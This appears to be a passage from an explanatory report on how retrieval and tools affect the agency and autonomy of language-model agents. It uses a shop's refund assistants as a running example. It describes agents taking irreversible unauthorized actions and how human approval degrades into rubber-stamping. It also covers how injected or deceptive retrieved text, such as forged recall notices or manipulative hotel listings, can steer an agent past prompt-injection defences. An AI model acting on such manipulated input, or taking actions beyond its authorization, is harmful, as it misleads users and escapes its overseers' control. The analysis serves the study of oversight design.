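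Cleo's message gets past all these defences. A well-trained model follows the shop's policy, the filter finds no injected instruction, the fences allow an $80 refund on her own order, and CaMeL's program runs as the shop intended. Debenedetti and colleagues noted the same weakness in systems that isolate the planner. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a hotel's listing can manipulate the recommendation without causing the agent to take any unexpected action.

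The defences do limit Cleo's refund to the $80 she paid. An employee reading the same message could make the same mistake, and shops dealt with false claims long before they used language models. They ask for the broken item back, check the delivery company's records or limit the number of claims per customer. Tracking where data came from can help the shop decide where it needs such checks, because the labels show which refunds are based only on the customer's word.

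The problem is harder when retrieved text should determine what happens next. In one of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, taking the amount and recipient from the bill. A policy of rejecting everything in the file would make the task impossible, but accepting everything would let anyone who could alter the file redirect the payment. The developer could allow payments only to suppliers the user has paid before, but that would also block payment of genuine bills from new suppliers.

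Newer tests include more of these tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses one called AgentDyn, in which agents have to plan as they go and some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that resists attacks by ignoring all third-party instructions will do badly on such a test.

The shop would face this problem if a manufacturer's recall notice told retailers to stop asking for photographs and refund every affected kettle. E should probably act on a genuine notice and ignore a forged one, but the two could contain the same words. The shop could write a second refund procedure in advance and let a notice activate it only if the notice comes from the manufacturer's own site and lists the kettle's model number. A notice asking for another step, such as collecting serial numbers, would have to go to an employee because the shop had not already decided to let a notice trigger that step.

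## Do retrieval and tool use make a model more autonomous?

People might call assistant C autonomous because the model chooses its own searches, and assistant E autonomous because it can issue refunds without an employee's approval. Adding retrieval or tools doesn't automatically give a model either kind of autonomy. B has retrieval, but its host program searches for every question whatever the model writes. D has the same refund tool as E, but its refunds need an employee's approval. Tools could still make models more autonomous in practice, because few people want to approve hundreds of steps.

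### How a model directs its own search

Much of today's model-directed retrieval follows a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested on questions to be answered using Wikipedia. The model writes a thought, such as what it still needs to find out, and then an action. The host program carries out the action and adds the result to the context before the model writes its next thought. In this test, the model had three actions: search for a page by name, look up the next sentence containing a phrase, or finish with an answer.

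In their notation, ReAct enlarges the set of actions $\mathcal A$ with the set of all possible pieces of text, $\mathcal L$:

$$\hat{\mathcal A}=\mathcal A\cup\mathcal L$$

A thought belongs to $\mathcal L$. It changes the context the model reads next but has no effect on anything outside. The loop works the same way whatever the actions do. Yao and colleagues also used it in a text-based game where the actions moved objects around a simulated house.

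Letting the model direct its own searches did not always help. On questions that needed two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning without search. ReAct did better at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. In a sample of its wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions, 47% came from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. Combining search with unaided reasoning produced the best scores, and a fixed rule determined when to switch between them. For example, if the model had no answer after seven steps, the system switched to answers reasoned out without search.

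In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge when a search would help. They added special tokens to its vocabulary. One group indicates whether to retrieve (yes, no or continue), and others rate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer. GPT-4 labelled examples, a smaller model trained on those labels inserted the tokens into training text, and the final model learned to predict them like any other word.

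A developer can leave the decision to the model or set a threshold $\delta$, so that the system searches whenever

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})+p(\text{continue})}>\delta$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to searching. The system will search if the threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.4, even though the model's output is the same. So even when a model appears to decide to search, the developer may have set how readily it does so.

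### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model try search strategies and strengthens those that lead to correct answers. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small Qwen models this way. The model marks a search query with tags, the host program inserts three Wikipedia passages, and the model continues. A run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its action limit. If the model writes neither a search nor an answer, the host program adds a line, written as if by the model, that admits the mistake and promises to rethink.

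The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no separate reward for a sensible query or penalty for a wasted one.

A run mixes text that the model wrote with text that it retrieved, and Jin and colleagues trained only on the model's own part. Simplified to a single run, the training objective is

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_t I(y_t)\,J_t(\theta)$$

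where $J_t$ is the objective at token $t$, and $I(y_t)$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage. If a run contains 60 tokens by the model and 440 from Wikipedia, only the 60 count. Without this mask, training would also adjust the model's tendency to produce the Wikipedia text, which it only read. Across seven sets of questions, the larger model averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

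An ordinary retrieval pipeline with a model of the same size averaged 30.4%. The gap between the two systems overstates the benefit of letting a model direct its own search, because the pipeline's model had not received the same training. Reinforcement learning without search reached only 27.6%, so the training alone doesn't explain the gain. With a model less than half the size, the improvement over the pipeline was much smaller, from 27.0% to 33.6% at best.

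As training went on, the model searched more often, although the reward had no term for searching. Searches helped it reach correct answers, so training reinforced them. A developer who rewards only results may therefore get a system that takes more steps on its own, up to the limit the host program sets.

### Hundreds of steps without a write tool

Commercial products have extended this loop into "deep research". *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Kimi-Researcher and Gemini Deep Research among the main examples. *Seer* (2026) defines a deep-research agent as one that uses a language model to decide what to search for, read and verify. In each round, the agent either makes one or more tool calls or submits its final answer.

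Such a run often takes hundreds of steps, and even specially trained models may overlook evidence or fail to connect documents, according to *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026). Researchers continue to build on the earlier training methods. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) uses Search-R1 as its baseline, and *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a nine-billion-parameter model for long searches.

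An agent's tools can be modest. The agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) has four, for searching the web, opening pages, searching Wikipedia and running code. None is specifically for changing data, though what the code can change depends on the sandbox it runs in.

Suppose the shop asks C to check overnight whether any of its 300 kitchen products are under recall. C makes 400 searches while nobody watches and leaves the manager a report for the morning. The searches may have revealed information to other companies, but C has not changed any of the shop's records or made any payments. On the same night, E reads one message, makes one call and sends a customer $80, all in far fewer unsupervised steps than C took.

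### The user's role

Feng and colleagues would distinguish these systems by what the user does. Their example is a research agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, working for a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user's role changes while the model and tools stay the same.

An agent can become more autonomous without any change in its tools if the user takes a less active role. As an *operator*, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a report. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the work and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the research. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent, for instance when a website requires a login. An *observer* can only read the agent's log and switch the agent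 off.

In the shop, D's employee is an approver and E's is at most an observer. This stretches the definition slightly, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. A customer who wants a refund they shouldn't get would be a poor approver.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) use "autonomy" in a different sense in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, where they measure it by how well an agent performs as tasks become more complex. By that measure, any tool that helps a model complete harder tasks makes it more autonomous, even if a person approves every call.

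Feng and colleagues come close to this view in proposing a way to measure autonomy. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it does too badly, a user gives it increasing help until it reaches a chosen success rate. Its level of autonomy depends on the least help it needed. If an agent fails alone because it lacks recent information, adding search could let it pass without help and raise its measured autonomy, although nobody has changed the user's role. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, which is useful to know before deciding how much to allow.

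### Reading as a form of agency

Safin and Balta adapt these five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency. At agency level 1, a model works only from the text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. Level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources, level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Reading counts as agency because what a system can do depends on the information it can reach as well as the actions it can take.

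An addition raises a model's agency only if it helps with the task. Access to the refund policy raises an assistant's agency when customers ask about refunds, but a second copy doesn't. Approval doesn't affect agency. D and E are both at level 5 because both have a tool that makes payments. Staging the refunds would lower both to level 4.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats reading differently, scoring a system 0 for *efficacy*, its causal impact on the environment, if it can only observe. Efficacy is one of four properties the paper uses to describe agents, along with autonomy, goal complexity and generality. It runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how much a system can change and where. The paper distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. The score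 for a system that can only observe is 0 in all three.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools. The paper gives it an efficacy of 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. By that reasoning, a chatbot that can also search should not score 0. The two ratings are consistent only if "observation only" describes a system whose output reaches nobody, which would exclude nearly every retrieval product.

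The table applies the three accounts to the shop's assistants. None of the papers discusses these systems, so the entries are inferences from the papers' definitions.

| Version | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Agency, 1 to 5 (Safin and Balta) | Efficacy, 0 to 5 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Operator | 1 | 2, through the customer |
| B | Operator | 3 if the host program's search counts, otherwise 1 | 2, through the customer |
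| C | Operator in a chat, close to observer overnight | 3 | 2 through its readers, 0 if only its tools count |
| D | Approver | 5 | 2, because an employee decides |
| E | Observer | 5 | About 3, because no employee decides |

The accounts disagree most about the step from A to C. Safin and Balta count it as a rise of two levels, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would leave efficacy unchanged, though they say outside knowledge can let an agent pursue more complex goals. Feng and colleagues would count web access towards agency, but it would not change the user's role.

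The two schemes also rate D and E differently. Safin and Balta give them the same agency because they have the same tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, read literally, make D's refunds mediated because they need an employee's decision, so removing the employee raises efficacy as well as autonomy. Their scheme has no obvious place for software that moves money directly, since a bank transfer neither passes through a person nor handles a physical object.

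The disagreement is partly about words, since "agency" in Safin and Balta's sense includes perceiving, while "efficacy" is about causing. But the choice between them matters if a company or regulator sets safeguards by level. A rule based on efficacy could exempt a read-only assistant that sees confidential files, even though EchoLeak showed that such an assistant can leak them. A rule based on agency would at least count that access. Efficacy is more useful for deciding who should approve a payment, because it separates a system that advises from one that pays.

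### Why agency and autonomy pull against each other

Safin and Balta accept that agency and autonomy are separate dimensions but argue that developers cannot choose them separately. When people are less involved, they catch fewer of the system's mistakes, so it should have less power to make serious ones.

A rough calculation illustrates the argument. Let $p$ be the chance that a request leads to a wrong refund, $h$ the share of wrong refunds that an employee catches, and $c$ the cost of each one. The expected loss per request is

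$$p\,(1-h)\,c$$

With $p$ at 2%, $h$ at 90% and $c$ at $80, D loses 16 cents per request. E has no employee to catch mistakes, so it loses $1.60. To lower E's loss to 16 cents, the shop could cap E's refunds at $8 or reduce E's error rate to 0.2%.

Their example of a combination that allows high autonomy is an "autonomous monitor" with read-only access. It scans new legislation all day, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor watches for problems. It can't alter an official record, so a mistake does less harm. Posting to a dashboard is still a write, though, and a wrong briefing could mislead everyone who reads it, although the risk is lower than with payments.

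In one example, developers gave an agent that emails a public body's documents to its departments more autonomy as its reliability improved. The original design had an expert confirm every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the developers dropped this step and sent only the low-confidence cases to an expert, while the agent kept its email tool throughout.

Safin and Balta sketch the trade-off as curves and say that quantifying it needs further work. Their argument about which combinations are wise doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, who say only that the combinations are possible.

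### When approving every step becomes impractical

Autonomy may not be a free choice once a model has tools. A model without tools produces one reply, which a person can read before acting on it, but a model with tools may take hundreds of steps. If an employee needed 15 seconds to approve each of C's 400 overnight searches, the job would take 100 minutes, and most of the approvals would be meaningless. Most developers would remove the approvals, so having tools would lead to a more autonomous system.

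The objection holds if every step needs approval, but a developer can choose which steps need it. If D makes 400 searches and then proposes one refund, the employee only has to decide on the refund. The employee's workload depends on the number of consequential calls, and read-only tools add few of those if the shop has limited what their requests can reveal.

Human approval is harder to maintain when a model makes many consequential tool calls. Approving 1,137 recall refunds one by one, at 15 seconds each, would take nearly five hours. To save time, the shop could have an employee approve the whole list at once or check only the unusual cases, but each refund would then get less attention.

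A person overseeing an agent may not exercise judgement. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for systems with approvers. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval poses similar risks to an agent that needs no approval. Users may also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a study that Lassiter and Bent describe.

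### How much autonomy people allow

The best available evidence on how autonomously models act in practice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It examined sessions of Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

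Autonomy was greater on harder tasks and among more experienced users.

| Measure | Simplest tasks or newer users | Complex tasks or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The fall from 87% to 67% fits the objection about impractical approvals, and Anthropic suggests that explanation. But experienced users, who tend to allow more autonomy anyway, may also take on more of the complex tasks. The study did not compare agents with more and fewer tools, or separate reading from writing, so it cannot show that the tools caused the difference.

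The figures for Claude Code suggest that a model's autonomy depends heavily on its user. Experienced users had the same product as new ones but let it run without approval about twice as often. They also interrupted it more, which suggests that many had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, so experience may not explain all of the change.

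The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible step could be much higher. If every task consisted of 124 searches and one payment, only 0.8% of the calls would be irreversible, but every task would include one. In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. The calls could not be grouped into complete tasks, so the data don't show how many tasks included an irreversible step.

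Claude's ratings also suggest that calls that only read data can be risky. On a scale from 1 to 10, calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that traded cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it treats the scores as rough comparisons. Even so, the ratings fit poorly with a scheme that gives every observation-only system a zero.

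When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, calls labeled as having no human involvement nearly always had none, but some calls labeled as having human involvement also had none. The percentages for human involvement are therefore upper bounds. However, a customer might review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see, and the figures would miss that review. All the data come from one provider, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest calls may have been tests.

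The figures are also from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default for many users, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably higher now. A company can change how much autonomy thousands of people give a model by changing a default, without adding any tools.

Anthropic argues that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, rather than require human approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but approvals do take time, which supports part of its case. Intervening helps less with payments, which may go through before anyone notices the mistake.

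### Autonomy and tools in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools as separate considerations in deciding whether a general-purpose model has "systemic risk". Providers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, but must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does.

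The list includes the model's size, its training data and computing power, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many businesses and people use it. Another item covers tests of the model's capabilities, where the annex names its level of autonomy and scalability separately from the tools it has access to. A model with many tools therefore doesn't automatically count as highly autonomous, but both tool access and autonomy can contribute to a designation.

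The annex doesn't define a level of autonomy or distinguish read-only tools from write tools. It also treats access to tools as a property of the *model*, although the host program usually determines it. The shop's five assistants use the same model, but the Commission would get different answers about its tools depending on which assistant it examined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about efficacy, which can vary hugely for one model depending on its tools and surroundings. An assessment would be more informative if it covered several realistic configurations, including ones the model's developer doesn't sell.

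### Whether agents know when to stop

An agent could limit its own autonomy by asking for help at the right moments. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval before an action. These counts don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

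Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested this more directly. At each decision, an agent could ask the user, search without changing anything, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted option at each, including those the agent had not chosen, and let the agent finish the task each time. This produced 3,115 outcomes.

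They scored each option $a$ in situation $x$ as

$$Q(x,a)=p_{\text{success}}-\lambda\,c-\eta\,p_{\text{critical}}$$

where $p_{\text{success}}$ is the chance of completing the task, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the chance of an irreversible action without the required authorization. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how much cost and danger matter. By this score, always committing was the worst of 18 strategies, and always asking was the second worst. Always searching came close to the best fixed choice, which makes sense because a search is cheap and changes nothing.

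Liu and colleagues then trained a small controller to choose among the four options for agents built on Qwen3 models. When the controller directed almost every step, the agent's task score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.03 when the controller handed control back after choosing the same option three times in a row. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the average gains were between 0.02 and 0.06, but for two of the three models the uncertainty range included zero.

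Critical errors became more common in every such test for which the researchers reported them, so the controller made the agents more successful but less safe. Searching first offered little protection. About 4.8% of runs that began with a search ended in a critical error, compared with 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible action. The comparison is loose because irreversible actions were available at only some decision points. Still, an agent that searches first can do something unauthorized later.

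The experiment tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on one simulated benchmark, so stronger models may handle these moments better. The errors Liu and colleagues counted also depended on an environment that accepted unauthorized actions. D's host program holds every refund until an employee approves it, so a model that fails to stop when it should can propose a wrong refund but cannot pay it.
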